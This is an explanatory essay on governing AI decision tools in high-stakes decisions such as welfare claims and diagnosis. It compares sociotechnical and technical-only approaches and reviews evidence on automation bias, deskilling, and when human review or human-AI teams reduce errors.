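# Sociotechnical and technical-only approaches to governing AI in high-stakes decisions

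## Decision tools, human review and the two approaches to governing them

Public agencies, courts, banks, employers and hospitals use software, some of it AI, to help decide who gets bail, a benefit payment, a loan, a job or a treatment. These decisions are high-stakes, meaning they can seriously affect a person's liberty, health, income, family or legal rights. A *decision tool* is software whose score, ranking, recommendation or text somebody uses to make a decision about a person. It can be as simple as a points formula or as complex as a large language model.

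There are broadly two approaches to governing such tools. One is to improve the tool and have a person check its output. The other, the *sociotechnical approach*, is to govern the tool, the people who work with it, their organisation and the rules they follow as a single system that produces the outcome.

### A benefits agency and its caseworker

A hypothetical welfare agency receives 10,000 benefit claims a month, and about 200 of them contain a serious error or a false statement. The agency has bought a tool that compares each claim with past cases and gives it a score, which is the estimated probability that the claim is wrong. The tool flags the 500 claims with the highest scores. A caseworker reviews each flagged claim and either clears it or sends it to an investigator. The agency suspends payment during an investigation, so if the caseworker fails to clear a wrongly flagged claim,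 a household can lose several weeks of income.

The caseworker is the *reviewer*, the person who checks, accepts or changes the tool's output in a particular case. Clearing a flagged claim is an *override*. The company that built the tool is the *provider*, and the agency that uses it is the *deployer*.

*Human in the loop* means that a person takes part in each decision the tool informs. The agency has this for the 500 flagged claims, because no investigation starts until the caseworker acts, but not for the other 9,500, which it pays without further review. The caseworker can therefore protect a household from a wrong flag but can't catch a wrong claim that the tool missed, so saying that the agency "keeps a human in the loop" would be true only for the first kind of mistake.

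With a human *on* the loop, the tool would open investigations by itself while a supervisor watched the cases and stopped some of them. With a human *over* the loop, a manager or a board would set the threshold for a flag, look at the results every few months and be able to withdraw the tool. Some writers say "over" where others say "on". The wider legal term, *human oversight*, covers any arrangement in which people monitor, correct or stop a decision tool. *Institutional oversight* is review of whether and how the agency may use the tool, rather than review of single outputs.

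### Repairing the model, adding a reviewer

The *technical-only approach* governs risk through properties of the tool and its interface, without changing the surrounding organisation. In its more familiar form, engineers repair the model, starting by measuring how well it performs. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 claims are wrong, and that 150 of the agency's 500 flags fall on these. The tool has flagged 350 correct claims and missed 50 wrong ones. Those 400 mistakes give it an accuracy of 96%, but a tool that never flagged any claim would be 98% accurate. Engineers therefore also report the share of flags that are right (150 of 500, or 30%) and the share of wrong claims that the tool catches (150 of 200, or 75%).

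A tool is *calibrated* if, among all claims with score *s*, a fraction *s* turn out to be wrong, or P(wrong | score = *s*) = *s*. If only a tenth of the claims that score 0.3 turn out to be wrong, a caseworker who takes the score at face value will open too many investigations, even if the tool ranks the claims in the right order.

*Fairness measures* compare the tool's performance between groups of people. Suppose single parents filed 3,000 of the month's 9,800 correct claims and received 210 of the 350 wrong flags. Their rate of wrong flags is 7%, compared with about 2% for everybody else. One common measure requires these rates to be equal, while others compare calibration or the share of wrong claims caught. If engineers find a gap, they can retrain the model on better data, drop an input or move the threshold.

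The other form of the approach adds a reviewer and improves what the reviewer sees. The provider might show the reasons for a flag and how uncertain the score is, or ask the caseworker to record a view of the claim before seeing the score.

Some critics count the caseworker as a technical fix because of the role the design gives that person. The agency places the caseworker between the tool and the claimant as one more component, with a defined input (a flag and a score) and output (clear or investigate), and assumes that the caseworker will correct the model's errors. The design doesn't address the conditions that determine whether the caseworker can do so, such as the time available for each file. If one caseworker handles all 500 flags in a month of 20 seven-hour working days, each file gets just under 17 minutes. If a proper check requires telephoning the claimant and an employer and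 waiting for a payslip, a clearer screen won't make it fit into that time. A second caseworker might, but hiring one is an organisational decision, as is changing the rule that suspends payment before anybody has established that the claim is wrong.

This criticism doesn't apply to every agency that adds a reviewer. An agency would be changing much more than the tool if it also cut the caseload, let caseworkers overrule the tool without penalty, and tracked which overrides were right.

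"Technical-only" is mostly a critics' label, and few people would apply it to themselves. It describes a pattern of emphasis. An engineer who spends a year on calibration may think staffing matters but regard it as somebody else's job. Chen and Metcalf, two researchers at Data & Society, an independent nonprofit research institute, used the idea in this sense in a May 2024 policy brief, *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*. They wrote that many regulators and technologists concentrate too much on tuning algorithms for fair outputs, documenting the engineering, correcting training data and finding vulnerabilities. They called all of this necessary but objected that it implies a responsibility that begins and ends with the technical system. Every item on their list is work on the model or its documentation, so the argument about reviewers extends their reasoning to a case they did not discuss.

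The two sides therefore agree on more than their labels suggest. Oduro and Kneese, in another Data & Society brief, *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*, also said that they did not mean to devalue technical work. The two sides disagree about whether technical work is enough, with or without a human reviewer at the end.

### From coal mines to AI policy

The word "socio-technical" came out of research on British coal mining that began in 1949. Eric Trist, a founding member of the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, gave a first-hand account in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981). He described a newly nationalised industry in which productivity was not keeping up with mechanisation and absenteeism averaged 20%. Small crews had once handled the whole cycle of mining coal. Mechanised "longwall" working replaced them with large groups of men, each with a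 single task, coordinated by supervisors.

Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, returned to the South Yorkshire colliery where he used to work and found miners working a new seam, the Haighmoor, in a different way. Better roof control had made it possible to mine the seam "shortwall". The men, with union support, had proposed staffing it with largely self-governing groups that swapped roles and shifts and needed very little supervision. Trist reported low absenteeism, infrequent accidents and high productivity there, while the conventional faces in the same pit had the usual problems. Trist and Bamforth (1951) published the institute's first mining study, *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, and Trist, Higgin and colleagues later traced the whole approach back to it in *Socio-Technical Approach*.

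In Chen and Metcalf's version of this story, a mine owner hires the institute to find out why new machines have led to labour slowdowns. Trist's version has no such client. The state owned the mines, the research team was unwelcome at the coal face under the National Coal Board's auspices, and the miners had worked out their arrangement before any researcher arrived. The difference matters a little because, in Trist's account, the miners had found the better design themselves.

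Trist concluded from the Haighmoor seam that engineers had been following a "technological imperative" by designing whatever organisation the machinery seemed to require and trying to make up for the harm to workers afterwards. In his view, the miners had shown that there was a choice. He proposed treating a workplace as people and equipment together, with economic performance and job satisfaction both depending on how well the two fit. One seam is thin evidence for a general theory, and because the layout of the coal face had changed along with the organisation of the men, the comparison can't show how much each contributed. It does show that a mechanised pit could be run without longwall-style supervision.

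Trist wanted such studies at three levels, which apply fairly easily to the welfare agency. The *primary work system* is the caseworker's unit, including its staff, screens and files. The *whole organisation* is the agency, including its budget and targets. The *macrosocial* level includes benefit law, the politics of welfare fraud and the market in which the agency bought its tool.

The term has since appeared in official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes a voluntary framework for organisations that build or use AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature" and explains that risks and benefits can arise from the interplay of a system's technical aspects with how people use it, who operates it and its social context. NIST applies the same description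 to every characteristic on its list of what makes AI trustworthy, including seemingly technical ones such as reliability and safety. NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, but did not list the sociotechnical language for removal.

During the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, a proposal from European Parliament committees to require AI standards to take "sociotechnical aspects" into account failed, as Chen and Metcalf note. Researchers also disagree about what the term means. *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance* (Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results from a review of 1,525 articles. Some researchers used the term to make a technical product look legitimate or compliant, for instance by adding a checklist of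 social considerations at the end. Others tried to change how developers build and deploy systems, and a third group used the idea mainly to criticise the structures of power around AI. A requirement to "take a sociotechnical approach" could therefore mean a checklist or a redesign of the agency, unless whoever writes it specifies which.

### What Data & Society asks of policymakers

Chen and Metcalf want policymakers to ask what systems surround the technology, what problem it can actually solve, and what inequalities of power are involved.

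Their example for the surrounding systems is Sepsis Watch, a machine-learning program at Duke University Hospital that helps clinicians spot sepsis, which is often deadly and hard to diagnose. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the program and found that its designers had modelled physicians' diagnostic authority but had not considered that nurses and technicians would do most of the work of handling the program and interpreting its outputs. The program depended on that work and on training for those staff. The study is qualitative, so it identifies this as a cause of the program's success but does not measure how much it contributed. In the benefits agency, the equivalent would be the telephone staff who have to explain suspended payments but are not mentioned in the tool's specification.

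The example concerning the problem to be solved is closer to welfare. In 2016 US lawmakers required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to log their visits in an app that tracks their location. Many federal policymakers wanted to reduce fraud and waste. Much of an aide's work doesn't break down into discrete tasks that an app can record. Chen and Metcalf report that aides felt burdened, surveilled and in some cases criminalised, and that the quality of care, which the app was supposed to improve, suffered. A more accurate location tracker would not have solved these problems.

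They discuss power through the example of workers in Kenya who labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could filter toxic text out of a chatbot. The filter protected users by exposing poorly paid people whom the users never saw. They argue more generally that a technical repair can shift harm as well as reduce it, and that evaluating only the repaired product won't show where the harm went.

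In a companion document, *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, Chen and Metcalf recommend that regulators supplement technical audits with continuing evaluation of tools in real use, and stop the use of AI that can't be shown to be effective in the real world. They also want regulators to guarantee human recourse or appeal when a tool fails, and to give workers a say in the technology their employers introduce. Oduro and Kneese add that government should hire social scientists and humanities scholars without also requiring technical training, and should buy AI only from vendors that have done sociotechnical evaluation.

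Chen and Metcalf would prohibit AI in areas where the stakes are too high "regardless of technical accuracy", and their example, public benefits determinations, bears directly on the agency. A tool that only flags claims for a caseworker may not make a "determination", but that distinction is mostly formal if the caseworker nearly always follows the flag. The ban is also hard to reconcile with their description of the sociotechnical perspective as an empirical method. Such a method can show that a benefits tool does harm in practice, but banning a tool before anyone has studied it requires a further premise about what claimants are owed or how much risk is tolerable. A reader who doesn't share that premise can accept their analysis and still reject the ban.

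### Human factors

*Human factors* is a separate discipline, with its own experiments, that studies how people perceive, decide and act when they work with machines, and how to design systems that fit people's limits. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, places the field's turning point after the Second World War, when designers began to adapt the machine to the operator. Until then, organisations had relied on skill and training to adapt the operator to the machine. Xu lists the problems that decades of later research found in people who supervise automation: they lose track of the situation, struggle to intervene after being out of the loop, make biased decisions and let their manual skills decay. Xu expects that autonomous AI may bring the same problems.

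A human factors researcher studying the welfare agency might give sixty caseworkers the same files, show the tool's flags to a randomly chosen half, include some flags that are plainly wrong, and count how many of the wrongly flagged files each group clears. This experiment can detect *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, without enough independent checking. Random assignment also lets the researcher attribute the difference between the groups to the flags. The experiment can't show how the same caseworkers will behave after a year under a monthly target, or whether the agency should suspend payments at all.

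Those matters belong to the sociotechnical approach, which covers organisations, power and law as well as individuals and teams. Its evidence about causes is usually weaker because of this wider scope, since researchers cannot, for example, randomly assign a country's benefit law. The approach overlaps with human factors, which has a branch called macroergonomics that studies whole organisations. The two have been connected from the start, as the money for the Tavistock projects of 1949 came through a British government committee's Human Factors Panel. They often examine the same event but ask different questions. Oduro and Kneese cite US investigations of two crashes involving automated vehicles, where the vehicles had appropriate safety functions but the operators used them rarely or hesitantly. A human factors specialist would ask what the operators could see and how long they had been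 watching. A sociotechnical analyst would also ask who had trained them and who had decided that a lone operator was an adequate safeguard.

Three questions are open for the welfare agency and any body that regulates it. When caseworkers review the tool's output, do they catch more mistakes than they introduce? Does the wider framing, which looks at caseloads, incentives and law, turn up causes and remedies that work on the model and the screen would miss? And what should regulators require of the providers who build these tools and the deployers who use them?

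## How a reviewer comes to miss a tool's errors

A caseworker who checks a tool's flags helps only by disagreeing with the tool when it is wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on this kind of checking and concluded that people mostly can't do it reliably. The psychological research behind such conclusions describes several ways reviewers miss errors, and a remedy for one often does little for another.

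### Following the tool and waiting for it

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer makes a *commission error* by acting on a wrong output, as when a caseworker investigates a correct claim because the tool flagged it. An *omission error* is a failure to act because the tool raised no alarm, and it can happen even in a flagged file. If the tool highlights an odd address but not a misread payslip, the caseworker may check the address, find nothing wrong and never look at the payslip.

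Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave the classic demonstration in *Does automation bias decision-making?* They put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect. The students who had only their instruments outperformed those who also had the computer, so the computer made people worse at noticing what the instruments showed.

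Students in a simulator have little experience and face no real consequences. In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals. They attributed much of it to attention, because people with several tasks look less at whatever a machine is already monitoring.

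Recent experiments with doctors and language models have had similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

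The control group also had ChatGPT, so the trial measures how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice. It can't show that they would have done better with no advice. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

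Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them the answer of a language model called CORA, with the sources it cited, and let them revise. The physicians corrected 110 of their own mistakes and abandoned 23 right answers, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 17 of the 48 decisions where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the right answer.

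The citations seem to have mattered a lot. When physicians judged that at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician already partly persuaded by the answer might have read the source more generously, so deference could partly explain why physicians judged the sources supportive.

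Reported rates of automation bias vary partly because researchers use different denominators. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts judged tumour samples with AI advice, gives a rate of about 7%, with wrong advice overturning a right judgement in 38 of 560 assessments. (Correct advice corrected a wrong judgement in 29.) The dermatology study's rate of 17 out of 48 is far higher, but it counts only cases in which the advice was wrong, whereas the 560 assessments also include those in which it was right. As a share of all 736 decisions in the dermatology study, the 17 reversals come to about 2%. A hospital that wants to know how many patients the problem affects needs the rate across all decisions, while a regulator asking whether the reviewer works as a safeguard needs the rate when the advice is wrong.

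Not every study finds that people defer more to machines than to other people. In experiments in the Netherlands that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, participants followed an algorithm's advice about as much as the same advice from a human expert, including in a sample of 1,345 civil servants. This suggests that officials don't place special trust in computers. It is less reassuring about oversight, because a caseworker who defers to any second opinion will still accept a wrong flag.

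*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial in a working clinic. A classifier could barely distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. It therefore seems unlikely that the doctors copied the chatbot's output wholesale, although the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment.

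### When errors are rare

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people look at a pointer that moved round a blank dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. Their detection rate dropped after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who keep finding nothing tend to stop looking sooner. A more accurate tool can therefore be harder for a reviewer to check, because its errors are further apart.

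The caseworker in the benefits agency is fairly well protected against this, because 350 of the 500 flags, or seven in ten, are wrong. The caseworker would be less protected if the agency asked for a check of all 10,000 of the tool's outputs, because only one in 25 of those is wrong.

Most experiments on automation bias don't reproduce these conditions. In the Pakistani trial, half of the recommendations that the treatment group could consult were wrong, and each physician worked for only 75 minutes. Physicians who have just noticed an absurd suggestion have good reason to be careful with the next, whereas a doctor whose tool has been right for three weeks does not. For this reason, reviewers probably catch errors better in experiments than in practice, although real patients and real consequences may make doctors more careful.

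### Anchors and highlights

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to whatever number or answer came first. In a demonstration described in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median guess was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65.

Moving towards a decision tool's output is often sensible because the output isn't random, but it also influences reviewers when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to a standard risk category, with what they believed were suggestions from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least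 experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

These effects are very large, but they are responses to supposed AI advice whose error rate the experimenters chose. The experiments also can't show whether participants were anchored or deliberately chose to trust a system that had just been right ten times in a row. Anchoring isn't the whole problem, because asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the tool's doesn't solve it. Physicians in the dermatology study committed first and still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases in which CORA contradicted it with a wrong one.

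A tool can also change what a reviewer thinks the decision is about. Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) had 2,140 members of the public simulate two government decisions, whether to release a defendant before trial and whether to grant a loan. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score made more accurate predictions, but they also changed how much weight they gave risk relative to other factors. This shift reduced aid by 8.3% in the loan setting and widened the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% in the pretrial setting. None of these participants had misread the score. A judge who detains more people because a screen shows their risk, but not what a month in jail does to their jobs, may be using an accurate number to reach a worse decision, depending on how much the law says risk should count.

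When reviewers read images, the shift of attention sometimes shows in their eye movements. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around less while AI was marking possible polyps for them, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

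Alberdi and colleagues (2009) studied omission errors with alerting systems of this sort. They objected to the word "over-reliance" because they thought it suggests misunderstandings of what causes the errors and so leads to ineffective remedies. The objection seems right for at least some cases. If a tool marks nine out of ten suspicious spots, the absence of a mark is evidence that a spot is harmless, and a reader who treats it that way isn't being lazy. The reader's mistake is to give the missing mark too much weight, and a reader who is told to try harder still doesn't know how much weight to give it.

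### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, described the problem that is still central to this field. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, but the operator now gets less practice. A caseworker who never assesses a claim from scratch has the same problem, because judging whether a tool has wrongly flagged a claim requires being able to assess it.

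The best-known recent evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four centres introduced AI that marks polyps in real time and switched it on or off depending on the date. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 procedures before the study. They found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months after.

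The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload could have contributed. Even on days with AI, the detection rate was only 25.3%, below the rate before anybody had used it, which fits a general cause such as workload at least as well as it fits lost skill. However, the later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, and this should have raised the rate.

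A Norwegian trial has since followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Experienced endoscopists found one in 28.3% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after its removal, which was not a significant change. Inexperienced endoscopists found one in 31.9% of procedures before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal, and the final rate was not significantly higher than the first.

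The two studies are fairly easy to reconcile. In the Polish study, the odds of a detection fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), after adjusting for differences between patients. The Norwegian figure for experienced doctors, which wasn't adjusted this way, was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The intervals overlap, and the outcome measures differ. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish decline may therefore be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost a habit of looking hard rather than a skill, and "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it.

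Other evidence suggests that people can lose the skill itself. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and could no longer do several routine tasks when it was taken away. Newcomers may never acquire the skill. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed them on what they had learnt. The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, and diagnosing errors is a reviewer's job.

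### Do training and warnings help?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied two-person crews and people working alone, and found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors (following a wrong recommendation) but not omission errors (missing a problem the tool didn't flag). This may be because a trained person can become suspicious of a recommendation, but when the tool misses something there is no recommendation to suspect. Crews were as likely as individuals to make each kind of error. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

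Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that telling airline pilots they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors, but this finding comes from an after-the-fact analysis and may only mean that careful pilots tend both to feel accountable and to check. The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never been there, which is a problem for any agency that plans to verify its reviews by asking reviewers whether they checked.

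The Pakistani trial can't show how much its 20 hours of training helped, because both groups had received it. It does show that bad advice still made physicians with that training considerably less accurate.

Warnings about specific cases look more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The ratings averaged the judgements of three other language models, so they gave the physicians new information about which recommendations were doubtful, which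 a reminder to be careful would not have done. The trial tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show what would happen when the other three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### When review lowers the error rate

A reviewer who misses most errors still catches some, so none of the evidence above shows by itself that review is useless. For a yes/no decision the matter comes down to three numbers. Let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The mistakes left after review are the tool errors that the reviewer let through plus the new ones that the reviewer made:

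final error = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

This is smaller than *e* only if *eh* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or in other words if

*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 3% of right ones, so that *h*/*f* is about 13. If the tool is wrong 20% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 4 for review to help, and review cuts the error rate to 14.4%. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19, and review raises the error rate to 5.85%. Out of 10,000 outputs, the reviewer corrects 200 of the 500 wrong answers but changes 285 of the 9,500 right answers to wrong ones. This reviewer reduces errors only if the tool is wrong more than about 7% of the time.

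Whether a reviewer reduces errors depends on the error rate among the outputs they actually see. In the benefits agency, 70% of the flags are wrong, so even a rather poor caseworker reduces errors by checking them. This one would cut the share of wrong decisions among flagged claims to about 43%. If the same caseworker checked all 10,000 outputs, of which 4% are wrong, the error rate would rise to 5.3%.

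The counts that Chanda and colleagues published allow the same calculation for real doctors, though the questions were multiple-choice rather than yes/no. They imply that CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5%. The physicians got 31 of those 92 right (*h* = 0.34) and got 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right wrong (*f* = 0.10). The ratio *h*/*f* is a little over 3, and it would have had to exceed 7 for the physicians to improve on CORA's answers. CORA made the physicians much more accurate, but their final error rate of 17.4% was still higher than CORA's own. The physicians were answering a quiz, with no patients to examine, and the results don't show how often the same pattern occurs elsewhere.

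### Sensitivity and threshold

*Signal detection theory*, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s partly from work on radar, explains where *h* and *f* come from. Each output gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it looks. Assume that the impressions from right outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that those from wrong outputs follow the same distribution shifted up by an amount *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"). This *d′* is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The reviewer overrides whenever the impression exceeds a *threshold*, *c*. Then

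*h* = Φ(*d′* − *c*) and *f* = Φ(−*c*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the reviewer above, *f* = 0.03 gives a threshold of about 1.88, and *h* = 0.40 then gives a *d′* of about 1.63.

Sensitivity is hard to change, but a reviewer can move the threshold at will. Lowering it catches more errors and spoils more right answers. The ideal is to override only when the output is more likely wrong than right, which happens at

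*c* = *d′*/2 + ln((1 − *e*)/*e*)/*d′*

| Tool's error rate | After review, threshold 1.88 | After review, ideal threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 4.6% |

The reviewer's existing threshold is close to ideal for a tool that is wrong 20% of the time, but much too low for one that is wrong 5% of the time, where the ideal is about 2.62. At that threshold, the reviewer overrides 1.2% of outputs and corrects 16% of the errors, and review lowers the error rate from 5% to 4.6%. Telling this reviewer to be more sceptical would raise the error rate. To halve a 5% error rate, the reviewer would need to be much better at spotting wrong outputs, with a *d′* of about 2.8.

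A perfectly rational reviewer of a good tool looks complacent. Someone who lets 84% of the errors through could be inattentive, or could be doing as well as anyone can with that *d′*. The catch rate alone can't distinguish the two cases, so an agency that wants to tell them apart also has to measure wrong overrides. Part of the effect of rarity may also be rational, since people who expect few targets are right to demand stronger evidence before they report one. Remedies also differ in whether they change the threshold or *d′*. A general warning that AI makes mistakes mainly moves the threshold, while practice at unaided assessment, or a traffic light that draws on other models, can raise *d′*.

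These numbers assume, first, that both kinds of mistake do equal harm. If leaving a tool error in place does *k* times as much harm as wrongly overriding a right output, review is worthwhile when *h*/*f* exceeds (1 − *e*)/(*ke*). For the 5% tool, any *k* above about 1.4 justifies the reviewer who earlier looked harmful. Somebody has to choose *k* on grounds that aren't technical, and many people would set it higher than 1.4 when a missed error leaves a household without income for weeks and a wrong override leads to an overpayment that the agency might later recover.

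The 4.6% figure also assumes that the reviewer has only the information that produced a *d′* of 1.63. A caseworker who relies on the same file as the tool will tend to be misled by the same things. Calling the employer takes time, but it gives the caseworker information the tool didn't have, which can raise *d′* a great deal.

Finally, the calculation treats every output as equally likely to be wrong. Suppose the 5% tool gives usable scores that mark 2,000 of its 10,000 outputs as doubtful, and that 20% of those are wrong, compared with 1.25% of the other 8,000. If the original reviewer checks only the doubtful outputs, the number of errors falls from 500 to 388, which is an error rate of 3.9%. That is lower than the rate from applying the ideal threshold to every output, and the reviewer reads only a fifth of the files. The gain would be smaller if people also find the doubtful cases hard,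 because *h* would then be lower than 0.40 for the outputs being checked.

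## Whether people and tools together decide better than either alone

Rules that require a person to review a decision tool's output mostly assume that people and machines are good at different things, so combining them gives the strengths of both. Engineers have reasoned this way since at least 1951, when Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, listed routine, repetitive tasks among the strengths of machines and improvisation among the strengths of humans. Such lists later became known as "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

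The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price argued in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that this way of thinking misleads regulators, and called it the *MABA-MABA trap*. A policymaker worries that an algorithm will mishandle unusual cases, and adds a person because people handle such cases well. Crootof and colleagues accept that the lists are partly true, but object that a person and an algorithm working together change each other's performance. The person's flexibility can make up for the algorithm's rigidity, but human bias can also make the decisions less consistent, and the algorithm's speed can leave the person no time to think. The person's job also changes, often to watching for rare errors, which people do badly.

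In one of their examples, from 2017, the captain of the US Navy destroyer USS John McCain put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, which sounds prudent if people are better at coping with the unexpected. The captain didn't know that manual mode removed several safeguards and let the crew move steering control between stations without realising it. A screen showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman noticed. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died.

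A collision can show that a person and a machine working together don't always combine their strengths, but not how often they fail to do so. To find that out, researchers have to measure how well the person alone, the tool alone and the two together decide on the same kind of case.

### What counts as doing better

Let *L*(person), *L*(tool) and *L*(team) be the error rates of a person, a tool and the two working together. *Complementarity*, as *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it, means that the team makes fewer errors than either member:

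*L*(team) < min(*L*(person), *L*(tool))

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, use "synergy" to mean that a person and an AI together perform better than either alone. They use "augmentation" for the weaker result that the two together perform better than the person alone. A hospital that reports better diagnoses since its doctors got an AI assistant has shown augmentation. To show synergy, it would also have to show that the doctors and the assistant together diagnose better than the assistant alone.

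Complementarity, in which a person and a tool together outperform either alone, is possible only if the two make different mistakes. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) cites work by Hemmer and colleagues that traces complementarity to differences in information and capability. For example, a caseworker may have spoken to the claimant, while the tool may be better at comparing the claim with thousands of others.

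A person and a tool that make different mistakes can still do worse together than the tool would alone. Suppose a tool and a caseworker at the benefits agency each decide the same 100 claims. The tool gets 85 right and the caseworker gets 75. They are both right on 65 claims and both wrong on 5. They disagree about the other 30, where the tool is right 20 times and the caseworker 10 times. Someone who always knew which to believe would get 95 claims right, but someone who tossed a coin at each disagreement would average 80, which is worse than using the tool alone.

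To improve on the tool, the caseworker therefore has to settle more than 20 of the 30 disagreements correctly, despite getting 20 of them wrong when working alone. The same constraint appears in the earlier review formula, and it suggests that adding a weak reviewer to a strong tool will usually make decisions less accurate.

### Where experiments found gains and losses

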